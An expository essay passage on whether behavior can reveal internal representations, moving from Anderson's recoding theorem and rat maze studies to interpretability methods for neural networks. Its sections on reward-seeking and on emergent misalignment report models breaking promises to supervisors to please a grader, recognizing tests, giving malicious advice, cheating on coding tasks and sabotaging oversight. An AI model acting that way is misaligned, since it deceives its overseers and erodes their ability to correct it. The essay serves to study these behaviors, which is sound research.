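Now choose any rule g that gives every internal state a new code, with a different code for each state, so that a reverse rule, g⁻¹, recovers the original. Replace the three processes as follows, where g∘E means doing E first and then g:

E* = g∘E

T* = g∘T∘g⁻¹

D* = D∘g⁻¹

The new system stores everything in the new code. To transform a state, it converts the state back to the old code, applies T, and converts the result to the new code. It converts back once more to respond. Each conversion meets its reverse and the two cancel, which leaves:

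D*(T*(E*(s))) = D(T(E(s)))

The same cancellation happens at every step of a longer chain of transformations. The new system therefore goes through a matching series of states and gives the same response after the same number of steps.

Anderson's own illustration was the rotation of letters, and a smaller version is easy to write out. Suppose a person sees the letter R, either normal or mirrored, at a tilt of 0, 60, 120 or 180 degrees, and has to say which kind it is. In the picture theory, the state is a grid of light and dark cells, and T turns the pattern 60 degrees toward upright, which takes a second. When the letter is upright, the person responds. Let g replace each of the eight possible pictures with a short description. For a mirrored R tilted by 120 degrees, the two theories run like this:

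| Time | Picture theory | Description theory |
|---|---|---|
| Start | picture of a mirrored R, tilted 120° | (mirrored, 120) |
| 1 second | picture of a mirrored R, tilted 60° | (mirrored, 60) |
| 2 seconds | picture of a mirrored R, upright | (mirrored, 0) |
| Response | "mirrored" | "mirrored" |

Taken literally, T* redraws the picture from the description, turns it, and describes the result. But the only effect is to subtract 60 from a number, which a simple system can do directly. That system contains no picture, yet its response time rises by a second per 60 degrees, as in Shepard and Metzler's experiment.

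The argument requires the new code to keep every distinction that the old one made. If normal and mirrored letters had the same description, g⁻¹ would not exist, and the person would have to guess whether a letter was mirrored. Behavior can therefore show which differences a system's states preserve, even if it can't show in what form.

Anderson still saw a point in cognitive psychology. A model that covers a wide range of behavior can fail a test, and when it does, all its recoded versions fail too. He noted that no existing model came close to explaining all the results on imagery, and he thought building one that did was a better use of time than trying to decide between pictures and descriptions.

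### Timing and the cost of recoding

The weakest part of the argument concerns time. The new system takes the same number of steps, but each step may include two conversions that the old system didn't need. Anderson assumed that the new system works fast enough to keep pace. He granted that knowledge of the brain might one day rule this out, but said that psychologists didn't have it.

In *Distinguishing theories of representation*, Hayes-Roth (1978) replied that Anderson's theorem did not support the conclusions Anderson drew from it, because different representations can produce qualitatively different performance. This critique appeared in a journal in 1979 alongside one by Pylyshyn, who also objected to treating the speed of the conversions as a free parameter.

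A telephone directory shows why search time matters. If a million entries are in order of name, you can find a name by opening the directory in the middle, discarding the half that can't contain it, and repeating. This takes about 20 looks. If the same entries are in order of telephone number, finding a name takes about half a million looks on average. You can produce either directory by re-sorting the other, which is a recoding of the kind Anderson allowed. But a system with the second directory could keep pace with the first only by looking 25,000 times as fast. With a thousand entries, the two searches take about 10 and 500 looks, so it would have to be only 50 times as fast, and no single speed would work for both sizes. An experimenter who measured how search time grows with the number of entries would therefore have good evidence about which order the system uses.

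Anderson could answer that a brain might check all the entries at once and then wait before responding. Timing therefore counts against a representation only if we make assumptions about which basic operations the system has and how long they take. Pylyshyn wanted psychologists to establish these operations independently and then use the same ones to explain every task. They could not then change the assumed speed of a conversion to fit each experiment. According to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, Pylyshyn regarded "relative complexity evidence" as the main kind available for testing computational theories. This is evidence about how much harder one task is than another, such as search time that grows with the size of the directory.

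Pylyshyn's rule seems right, and it excludes many recodings that Anderson's theorem permits, but it sometimes leaves more than one possible representation. In the example of the tilted letter, subtracting 60 from a number is no harder than turning a picture, so the response times give no reason to prefer the picture.

Anderson thought that efficiency might show how many codes people have. The programming language INTERLISP stored information as lists, grids and strings, because programs that kept everything in lists were much less efficient. He found it plausible that people similarly have separate codes for abstract, spatial and verbal information. Simplicity, however, favored a single code with one set of laws. He doubted that either efficiency or simplicity could show what the codes were like.

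He allowed that decisive physiological data could settle the format, though he thought such data unlikely. Later brain scans showed activity during imagery in parts of the visual cortex that are laid out like a map of the visual field, and Kosslyn took this as support for picture-like images. Pylyshyn was still arguing against him in *Explaining mental imagery* (2003).

### Two grammars for the same sentences

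The philosopher W. V. Quine had raised a parallel problem about language in 1970. Two grammars can generate exactly the same sentences but divide them differently. One might divide "the old man" into "the" and "old man", and the other into "the old" and "man". Quine distinguished behavior that merely fits a rule from behavior that the rule guides. Everything a speaker says fits both grammars, so he asked what could show that the speaker is unconsciously following one and not the other. Chomsky replied that theories in physics also go beyond the evidence for them, and that linguists should look for further evidence as physicists do.

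In 1981 the philosopher Gareth Evans described evidence that could decide between two representations when behavior cannot. He considered a tiny language with ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences like "Ann swims". On one theory, the speaker has a list of 100 separate meanings. On the other, the speaker has 20 entries, one for each name and predicate, and a rule for combining them. Each sentence has the same meaning under both theories, so a fluent speaker's use of the language can't show which is right.

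Learning and injury can show which representation a speaker has. Suppose the speaker meets a new name in a single sentence, "Zoe swims", and learns what the sentence means. If the speaker has separate entries for words, the other nine sentences about Zoe should make sense at once, whereas a speaker with a list would have to learn each of them separately. If an injury destroys the entry for "Ann", all ten sentences about Ann should become unintelligible together, while damage to a list could remove any one sentence and leave the rest.

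We could extend Anderson's argument to cover learning and injury by recoding those processes too. But a defender of the list would have to suppose that an injury happened to destroy exactly the ten items that mention Ann, and that learning one sentence about Zoe happened to add nine more. A few such coincidences would make the list implausible.

### Recoding a neural network

For some neural networks, we can carry out Anderson's recoding with a line of algebra. Suppose one layer computes its hidden activations as h = Wx and the next computes y = Vh, where W and V are tables of weights. Let R be any rotation of the space of activations and R⁻¹ the rotation that undoes it. Replace W with RW, and V with VR⁻¹:

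(VR⁻¹)(RW)x = VWx

For example, suppose the hidden activations are (3, 4) and the output is h₁ + 2h₂, which is 11. Rotating the activations by 90 degrees gives (−4, 3). If the next layer now computes h₂ − 2h₁, the output is still 3 + 8 = 11. If the first unit stood for temperature and the second for humidity, the second now stands for temperature and the first for negative humidity. After a 45-degree rotation, each unit would hold a mixture of the two.

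This works because the layer is linear. If each unit also applies max(0, ·), a rotation usually changes the output, since it can make positive activations negative. But the output stays the same if we reorder these units, or if we double one unit's activation and halve the weights that later layers apply to it.

Anderson could not look inside a person to see which code was there, but anyone who has a network's weights can see whether the activations are (3, 4) or (−4, 3). We may still not know which description of those activations is right. In the two-lamp network described earlier, h₁ is the total light, h₂ is the excess over one full lamp, and the output is h₁ − 2h₂. We can also define u = h₁ − h₂, which is the total light capped at one full lamp, and write the output as u − h₂. Both descriptions are true of the same activations and give the right output for every input.

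The two descriptions also agree about interventions, once we translate between them. Raising the excess by 1 while holding u fixed means raising both h₁ and h₂ by 1, and under either formula the output then falls by 1. One reason to prefer the original description is that the network computes h₁ and h₂ in separate units and has no unit that computes u. This reason is harder to apply to a large language model, because researchers disagree about how often its features line up with single units.

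### Thousands of explanations for one network

Identifiability, a term from statistics, concerns whether the available evidence can in principle single out one account of a system's internals from its rivals. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined whether the standard tests in interpretability research can do this. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, which is the two-lamp task again. The network was small enough for them to check every part of it.

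They first looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that still give all the right answers when the rest is removed, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose value follows from the gates before it. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

In the two-lamp network, one unit can be read in more than one way. The activation h₁ is 0 with no lamp on, 1 with one lamp on and 2 with both. The unit computes OR if we count anything above 0.5 as "yes", and AND if we count only values above 1.5. The AND reading fails in this network because h₂ also computes AND, and two copies of AND are not enough to determine the right output. In a network with more layers and units, more combinations of readings are consistent with the output.

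Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms and searching for places in the network that might carry them out. To test each candidate, they copied part of the activations from a run on one input into a run on another and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm implied. Both algorithms had candidates that passed perfectly, 159 in total.

Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer interpretations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity.

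Some of these rivals are less troubling than their number makes them seem. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, and they count part of a network as a circuit if it works alone, even if the intact network also relies on other parts. A network with a spare copy of one mechanism would therefore have several perfect circuits. They also use logic gates, which have only yes-or-no values, to describe graded activations. "Total light" describes h₁ better than OR does, as we can confirm by setting the lamps to half brightness. However, their search for circuit interpretations left out gates spread over several units, so the true number is higher. Choosing the simplest explanation also left more than one candidate. They suggest that a good explanation should also account for the parts of the network that it leaves out.

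They acknowledge that their networks are toys and that large models might behave differently. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found a related difficulty in language models. Circuits made of large components, such as whole layers of units, varied little between examples of a task, but circuits for different tasks also shared most of their components. Circuits made of single neurons differed between tasks, but also between examples of the same task.

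### Any algorithm in any network

Copying activations between runs is the usual test of a more general idea called causal abstraction. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if some map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables makes interventions on the two correspond. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without limits on the map, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs it. The interventions have to use values that actual inputs could produce, and the proof makes five assumptions:

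- Someone could in principle list the possible inputs one by one, as with all finite texts.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activations that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and units to match the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Most of these assumptions are mild for language models, although the second and third can fail. The proof relies on each input producing distinct activations, from which a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input and therefore the value of every variable in the algorithm. When an experimenter swaps a variable, the map can supply activations that lead to whatever answer the algorithm requires. The network then contributes little more than a record of its input and a way to produce any output, much as Block's lookup table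 does.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on real language models of up to 410 million parameters. In one task, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to name Juana. The algorithm has a single variable for the order of the names. With a powerful nonlinear map, the algorithm fitted the models perfectly even when they had random weights and could not do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model, and their fit improved roughly as the model got better at the task. A nonlinear map did badly when tested on names that had not appeared in its training.

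Anderson's g and these unrestricted maps both make mimicry possible because the conversion can perform any amount of computation. Limiting the conversion helps in both cases. A map that fails on new names has probably memorized answers, so researchers should require success on new inputs, as Sutter and colleagues recommend. Researchers can also allow only linear maps, but then they must assume that the network encodes its variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because they see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be.

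How serious the dilemma is depends partly on how networks encode information. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a nonlinearly encoded causal variable in a pretrained large language model, though small recurrent networks that repeat sequences do have nonlinear encodings. Sutter and colleagues, however, cite several studies as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly. If linear encoding proves to be the rule, the restriction to linear maps will be a well-supported hypothesis and no longer just a convenience.

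### What word associations reveal

Despite these results, behavior can still separate accounts that differ in more than format. One approach is to ask only about properties that recoding would not change. In 1970 Shepard and Susan Chipman asked people to judge how similar the shapes of American states are, sometimes from outlines and sometimes from the names alone. The two sets of judgments agreed closely, which suggests that people's codes for Colorado and Oregon, whatever their format, are related to each other roughly as the states' shapes are.

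Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, tried a similar approach with 5,000 common nouns on eight language models, whose activations they could check. In a forced-choice task, each model received a noun with 16 others and picked the two most closely related to it. In a free-association task, it received a noun and produced five words of its own. The researchers collected more than 17.5 million trials and counted two nouns as similar if the model responded to them in similar ways. They then compared these similarities with the similarities between the model's activations for the same nouns. Rotating the activations doesn't change the similarities between them, so the comparison is unaffected by rotation, one of the differences that behavior can't reveal.

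The correlation was 0.43 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association. The difference probably comes from the tasks' design. In forced choice, every noun was a candidate for every other noun, so the model's responses to any two nouns were easy to compare. In free association, "doctor" and "surgeon" might produce lists with few words in common even if the model represents them as similar.

A correlation of 0.43 is substantial for a method that uses only the model's word choices. But a model's own similarities had a correlation of 0.74 with the average from the other seven models' activations, so much of this structure is common to language models in general. The researchers also used the other models' activations and two older language tools to predict similarities between nouns they had held back. Adding the model's own behavior raised the share of variance explained from 57% to 59% on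 average, so behavior added a little information about what was particular to each model. Schiekiera and colleagues note that their results are correlational and don't show that these activations cause the word choices.

### Giving models contrasting beliefs

Another approach is to create a situation where the rival accounts predict different behavior. During training, an automated process called a grader scores many of a model's outputs. A model that does what its developers want and a model that does whatever it believes the grader rewards will act alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed.

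Researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. If the model follows its developers, it should break the promise more often when it believes leadership wants the task finished. If it follows the grader, it should do so more often when it believes the grader rewards finishing.

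The models came from early and late stages of a capabilities training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's behavior therefore depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the early version's did.

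Stating the preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but a model may recognize this as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user. Using paired documents also controls for the possibility that reading about honesty makes any model more honest. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents had this effect, since both copies of the early version broke fewer promises than before. But both sets of documents discuss honesty and task completion, so the effect can't easily explain the gap of 78 percentage points between the two copies of the late version.

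A similar trend appeared in 14 coding evaluations that used harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the models increasingly followed the grader's preferences when these conflicted with those of users or developers. Their choices changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties.

An input-output theorist can accept all of this as a relation between training documents and later choices, since the researchers did not need to measure activations. The experiment identifies whose preferences guide the model's choices, but not the format in which the model stores them. It also does not distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval so that developers won't modify it. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. The second kind of model has no reason to please a grader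 that can no longer affect it, so researchers might distinguish the two by instilling another pair of contrasting beliefs, this time about whether the grader still has that power.

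## What direct access to the inside adds

A rat that runs reliably to food in a maze may have learned where the food is or which way to turn. Followers of Tolman and Hull argued for years over which of the two comes naturally to rats, and behavioral experiments gave conflicting answers. Decades later, neuroscientists temporarily switched off parts of rats' brains and found that the same rats can learn both.

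### Places and turns

Tolman's laboratory opened the dispute in 1946 with a maze shaped like a plus sign. Rats started from the north arm on some trials and from the south arm on others. One group always found food in the same arm, so it had to turn right from one start and left from the other. For a second group, the food moved so that the same turn always led to it. As Goodman (2021) recounts in *Place vs. Response Learning*, the first group learned much faster, and Tolman's laboratory concluded that heading for a place is simpler for a rat than making a particular turn.

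Hugh Blodgett and a colleague soon reported the opposite. They kept the starting arm and the food arm fixed, so rats could find the food by learning either the turn or the place. The only landmark was a reflective disc outside the maze. When they moved the disc to the other side of the room, most rats ignored it and made their usual turn. But the disc had the same flaw as the lamp in the sunburst maze, since a rat that followed the disc might only have learned to approach it. Later experimenters provided several landmarks, left them in place, and started the rat from the opposite arm. A rat that has learned the place then turns left and reaches the food, while one that has learned to turn right misses it.

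Results continued to vary with the conditions. Rats learned to go to a place faster than they learned to make a particular turn when the room had plenty to see, but the reverse was true in bare rooms. In most experiments with food, they went to the place after a little training and made the habitual turn after a lot. Frank Restle reviewed the evidence in 1957 and concluded that a rat uses whatever relevant cues it has and is not by nature a place learner or a turn learner. He thought further experiments to prove otherwise would be "fruitless".

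Restle's conclusion was sensible, and few psychologists pursued the matter afterward. But it left open what happens to the earlier learning when a rat switches from relying on places to relying on turns. The rat makes the same turn in the test whether it has lost its knowledge of the place or still has that knowledge and no longer acts on it.

### Switching off one kind of learning

Packard and McGaugh (1996) answered this in *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine Differentially Affects Expression of Place*. They trained rats to run from one starting point to one baited arm of a maze, four trials a day for 14 days. On days 8 and 16, each rat was tested once from the opposite start. Three minutes before the test, the experimenters injected lidocaine, a local anesthetic that briefly silences nerve cells, into both sides of either the hippocampus or the caudate nucleus,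 a region deeper in the brain. Other rats received salt water instead.

| Injection before the test | Day 8 | Day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Salt water | Went to the place | Made the usual turn |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | No preference | Made the usual turn |
| Lidocaine in the caudate nucleus | Went to the place | Went to the place |

The last entry matters most because it shows that the rats still knew where the food had been. By day 16 the untreated rats were turning out of habit, but rats with a silenced caudate nucleus went to the food's old location. The day 8 result for the hippocampus shows that the turning habit was not yet strong enough to guide the rats by itself. A general effect of the drug, such as grogginess, can't explain the pattern, because the same drug had different effects in the two regions.

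The experiment also depended on a well-chosen test of behavior. From the usual start, a rat reaches the food whether it heads for the place or repeats the turn. If Packard and McGaugh had tested the rats only from there on day 16, silencing either region would probably not have changed what the rats did, and they might have concluded that neither region mattered.

Hull and Tolman were therefore each right about part of what the rats learned. But a rat could go to a place without a map in Tolman's sense, by approaching a familiar arrangement of landmarks.

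### Place cells

Recordings from the hippocampus give more direct evidence about maps. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky described cells there, now called place cells, that fire mainly when a rat is in one part of its surroundings. In 1978 O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel argued that the hippocampus is Tolman's cognitive map. In 2005 Edvard and May-Britt Moser's group described grid cells in a neighboring region. Each grid cell fires when the animal is at any of many points that form a regular triangular pattern across the floor, which could help the animal keep track of distance and direction.

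Place cells confirm that states of a rat's brain carry information about location. A place cell usually keeps firing when the rat is in the same spot, even after an experimenter removes some of the landmarks, so it isn't responding to any single stimulus. Such states are a good part of what Tolman meant by a field map in the brain.

However, a cell that fires at the end of the left arm indicates only that the rat is there. To plan a shortcut, the rat also needs to know where that spot is relative to others, and a set of cells that each mark one place could lack that information, just as a list of room names lacks a floor plan. Recording from a cell also doesn't show that the animal uses it. In 2020, Nick Robinson and colleagues provided better evidence of use by activating a few place cells in mice running through a virtual corridor. Activating cells for behaviorally important locations biased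 what the mice did.

The closest match to Tolman's idea is a 2013 finding by Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster. Before a rat set off for a remembered goal, its place cells fired in a rapid sequence that traced a path from its location to the goal. The sequences predicted the rat's route even when that combination of start and goal was new. The rats had explored the whole arena, though, so the finding doesn't show that they could plan a shortcut across unfamiliar ground.

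### Reading, removing and adding

Researchers who study neural networks have counterparts to these methods. A probe plays the part of the recordings. In the simplest kind, the probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results, and answers yes if the sum exceeds a threshold. Training on labeled examples sets the weights. Ablation resembles the lidocaine. The researcher sets an activation to zero, or to its average, and observes what the network can no longer do. Steering adds something instead. If h is the list of activations and v is a direction thought to represent some property, the researcher replaces h with

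h + αv

and varies α, the strength of the push.

Ablation and steering are both interventions, and the two-lamp network shows why a probe can't replace them. Suppose we add a third hidden unit, h₃ = x₁, and give it no connection to the output. The other two units depend only on the total light, so they can't indicate which lamp is on. But a probe that reads all three units can detect perfectly whether the left lamp is on. Setting h₃ to 0 never changes the output, so the network carries information about the left lamp that it doesn't use.

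Ablation can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose the network has a spare copy of h₂, and the output depends on whichever copy is larger. Removing either copy alone changes nothing, but removing both makes the network fail. Large networks have similar backups, and researchers call the result the hydra effect. Steering can mislead too, because a strong push can move activations into a range that no real input produces, where the network's behavior may reveal little about how it normally works.

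A probe may also learn the wrong property. Friedman and Duede describe a probe for truth that researchers had trained on affirmative statements such as "China is bigger than the Vatican". It failed on negated ones. Later work by Bürger and colleagues suggests that this happened because models have two relevant directions. Let t be 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let p be 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. One direction carries t, and the other carries roughly t times p. The two are equal on affirmative statements, so the training data can't distinguish them. A probe that weights them equally computes t + tp, which is 0 for every negated statement, true or false.

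### The board inside an Othello network

The best-known use of these methods on a small network began with *Emergent World Representations* (2022), in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of legal moves in Othello. In this game, two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change color. The transformer received neither the rules nor a picture of the board, yet it learned to predict legal moves almost without error.

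Li's group then trained probes to read the state of each square from the activations. Linear probes did poorly, but nonlinear probes, which are themselves small networks, recovered the board with high accuracy. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the finding with a story about a crow that overhears a game from outside a window and begins to call out legal moves. You find a grid of two kinds of seeds beside the crow, and it matches the board. This suggests that the crow consults the seeds, but to make sure, you would have to move one and see whether the next call changes.

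Li and colleagues did the equivalent by altering the activations until the probe read a board with one disc changed. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained about 2.7 errors on average without the edit and about 0.1 with it. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce, so the network can't have been recalling similar games from its training. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats the edits as confirming that the board representation has a causal role, which seems right.

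A year later, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the linear probes had failed because they were looking for the wrong property. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that the network represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and not as black or white. Let r be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let m be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. With black as 1 and white as −1, the color of the disc is:

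color = r × m

No weighted sum of r and m equals their product, so a linear probe can't compute the color even if the activations contain both numbers. A nonlinear probe can, so the first probes had computed part of the answer themselves. With the new labels, a linear probe was enough. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes one that turns 512 activations into three scores for each square, and it worked even on a network with a single layer. Nanda's group could also change the network's moves by adding and subtracting the probe's directions.

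Later work supports the finding that these networks represent the board, but gives a less tidy account of how they compute it. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello. They matched the models' internal features to the board without labeled examples, with up to 99% accuracy, and the features were very similar across models. This makes it less likely that earlier probes had simply learned the board from their labels. It doesn't add to the evidence that the models use this representation, and the edits remain better evidence for that.

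In 2024 a group that included Adam Karvonen and Can Rager studied how the original network works out the board. They found many narrow rules, each for a few squares, instead of the single rule for flipping discs that a programmer would write. A network can therefore have a real internal representation of the board and still update it with many separate rules.

### Persona features and broad misbehavior

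The Othello researchers knew what to look for, because the rules of the game determine the board. In safety research, the relevant property is often unknown at the start. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that after they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they named emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause. They first showed that training data other than code could also produce the effect. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o, each on 6,000 examples of bad advice about one subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. They then asked 44 unrelated questions and counted answers that were malicious or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained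 on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Models trained on correct advice showed no such change. The effect also appeared in models without safety training, and after reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers.

To find out what fine-tuning had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o. They compared each feature's average activity before and after fine-tuning and picked out 1,000 features that had become more active. Then they steered the original model with each of these in turn and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers. Subtracting these ten from the fine-tuned models could also suppress misalignment.

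The strongest of the ten, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona feature, responds to text by morally dubious characters. Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm, such as bad advice given as a joke.

Evidence from outside the steering experiments also supports the label "persona". The feature is strongly active when users try to get around a model's safeguards by asking it to play a character. After reinforcement learning on wrong answers, reasoning models sometimes called themselves a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT" in their reasoning. Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters from its original training text. On this account, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, because doing so lowers the loss, and those characters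 also do other bad things. In terms of the kernel described earlier, insecure code and advice to rob a bank would be similar for the network because the same character would produce both.

The steering results may overstate how much each feature contributes at the levels that fine-tuning produces. For each feature, Wang and colleagues used the strongest push that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent, so the result is close to the most that the feature can do. They had also chosen the ten features for their large effects. Subtraction worked in several differently trained models, which makes a fluke in one model less likely. But this was not an independent test, because Wang and colleagues had picked the 1,000 candidate features by how much their activity increased in misaligned models of this kind.

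Each fine-tuned model had its own mixture of bad behaviors, and no single feature's effect matched any of these mixtures. For example, adding the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors, which a sarcasm feature did produce.

Looking inside a model can reveal signs of misalignment that a particular output test misses. Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad examples in the training data and found that misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice, or 75% of the code, was bad. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, although that model scored zero on the 44 questions. Other tests found that model more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. A defender of input-output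 theories can fairly say that these tests also detected the problem from outside, but someone has to think of such tests first, and a change in a known feature gives researchers a reason to run them.

The broad misbehavior was easy to remove. After 35 training steps on secure code, with four examples per step, only 0.1% of answers were misaligned. After as many steps on correct health advice, 0.5% were. The model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code, so this training mainly removed the broad misbehavior and not the original habit of writing insecure code.

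Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was an easy case. They already knew which behavior to explain, could reproduce it at will, and were comparing the same model before and after a short period of training. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) applies the same two-way steering test to open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, so other researchers can now check the approach without access to OpenAI's models.

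### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analyzed the scans in a standard way. Parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond because the analysis had not corrected for the number of regions it tested. A scan contains thousands of small regions, and if each has a 5% chance of looking active by accident, 1,000 regions will produce about 50 false alarms.

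Méloux and colleagues argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that research on neural networks has the same trouble and worse. They gave BERT, a language model, random weights, so that it had learned nothing, then ran 300 film reviews through it and looked for activity that correlated with whether a review was positive. Many correlations passed the usual 5% significance test. A simple probe also predicted the reviews' sentiment better than one would expect from an untrained network.

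The probe succeeds because a network with random weights still turns different words into different activations. Reviews that contain "awful" therefore produce different activations from reviews that contain "wonderful", and a probe with labeled examples can learn which activations go with which label. The probe itself learns to classify the reviews, using information from the input that the activations preserve.

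Other methods fail in similar ways. Méloux and colleagues cite a 2018 finding that heat maps of the pixels responsible for an image classifier's answer can look just as plausible after someone randomizes the classifier's weights. Thomas Heap and colleagues found in 2025 that sparse autoencoders extract features that seem meaningful from random transformers. Interventions only partly protect against this, for two reasons. A large network often has several pathways that could each produce the same behavior, and Sutter and colleagues showed that a very flexible method can fit an algorithm to a random network.

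Correcting for the number of tests removes the false correlations in BERT, but it doesn't help when an effect is large compared with chance and no larger than in a random network. For these cases, Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the whole analysis on a copy of the network with random weights and reporting how much better the real one does. Researchers can also randomize one part at a time, or use a copy from early in training. Neuroscientists have no equivalent control, because they can't build a brain with the same anatomy and no learning. Méloux and colleagues consider the comparison a minimal requirement, since an explanation can do better on the real network than on a random one and still be one of several that fit equally well.

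The Othello result easily meets this standard. When Li's group ran the control, their nonlinear probes were wrong about roughly a quarter of the squares with a random network, compared with under 2% for the best layer of the trained one. Wang and colleagues used a different kind of control for the persona features. They compared models trained on bad advice with models trained on good advice about the same subjects, and the rise in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others.

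### Neurons, features or something larger

Researchers must also decide what to intervene on. Early interpretability researchers studied single neurons, the units in a network's hidden layers, but became discouraged when many seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has units, and researchers turned to sparse autoencoders to separate these features.

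Nick Cammarata, who had helped find the early examples at OpenAI, rejected this explanation in October 2026, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, himself included, had misread the evidence. According to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape common to both. He also retrained versions of InceptionV1 with a more modern design but the same size and data. In the new versions, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

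Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In a language model with 32 billion parameters, he estimates that about 90% of these have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures of jobs make sense given how they developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on the cutoff for weak activations and on what counts as a single job.

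In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used a different measure, which considers what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. For example, one neuron in a Llama model is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the apostle John as author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, which connects two otherwise unrelated subjects. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons mostly represent related concepts.

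The disagreement is therefore partly about what it means for a neuron to represent one thing. The "John" neuron does two unrelated jobs if we judge it by its inputs, but only one if we judge it by its output. Neither answer is wrong, but the second is more useful for predicting the effect of removing the neuron.

Comparing sizes also helps reconcile the two sides. Each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to the residual stream, a list of numbers. In the Llama model with eight billion parameters, this list has 4,096 entries, and 458,752 neurons write to it. At most 4,096 directions in the stream can be perpendicular to one another, so the neurons' contributions must overlap there, even if each neuron has a single job. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) therefore expects superposition in the stream but not in the neurons, where it would create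 too much noise.

It is more doubtful that single neurons make whole networks understandable. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that describing a model with neurons takes no more active parts than describing it with sparse autoencoders. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal, Cammarata and colleagues, 2026) later tested how many neurons one model needs for each word. In each layer, this model selects which parts to use for a word. Keeping just the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in those parts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

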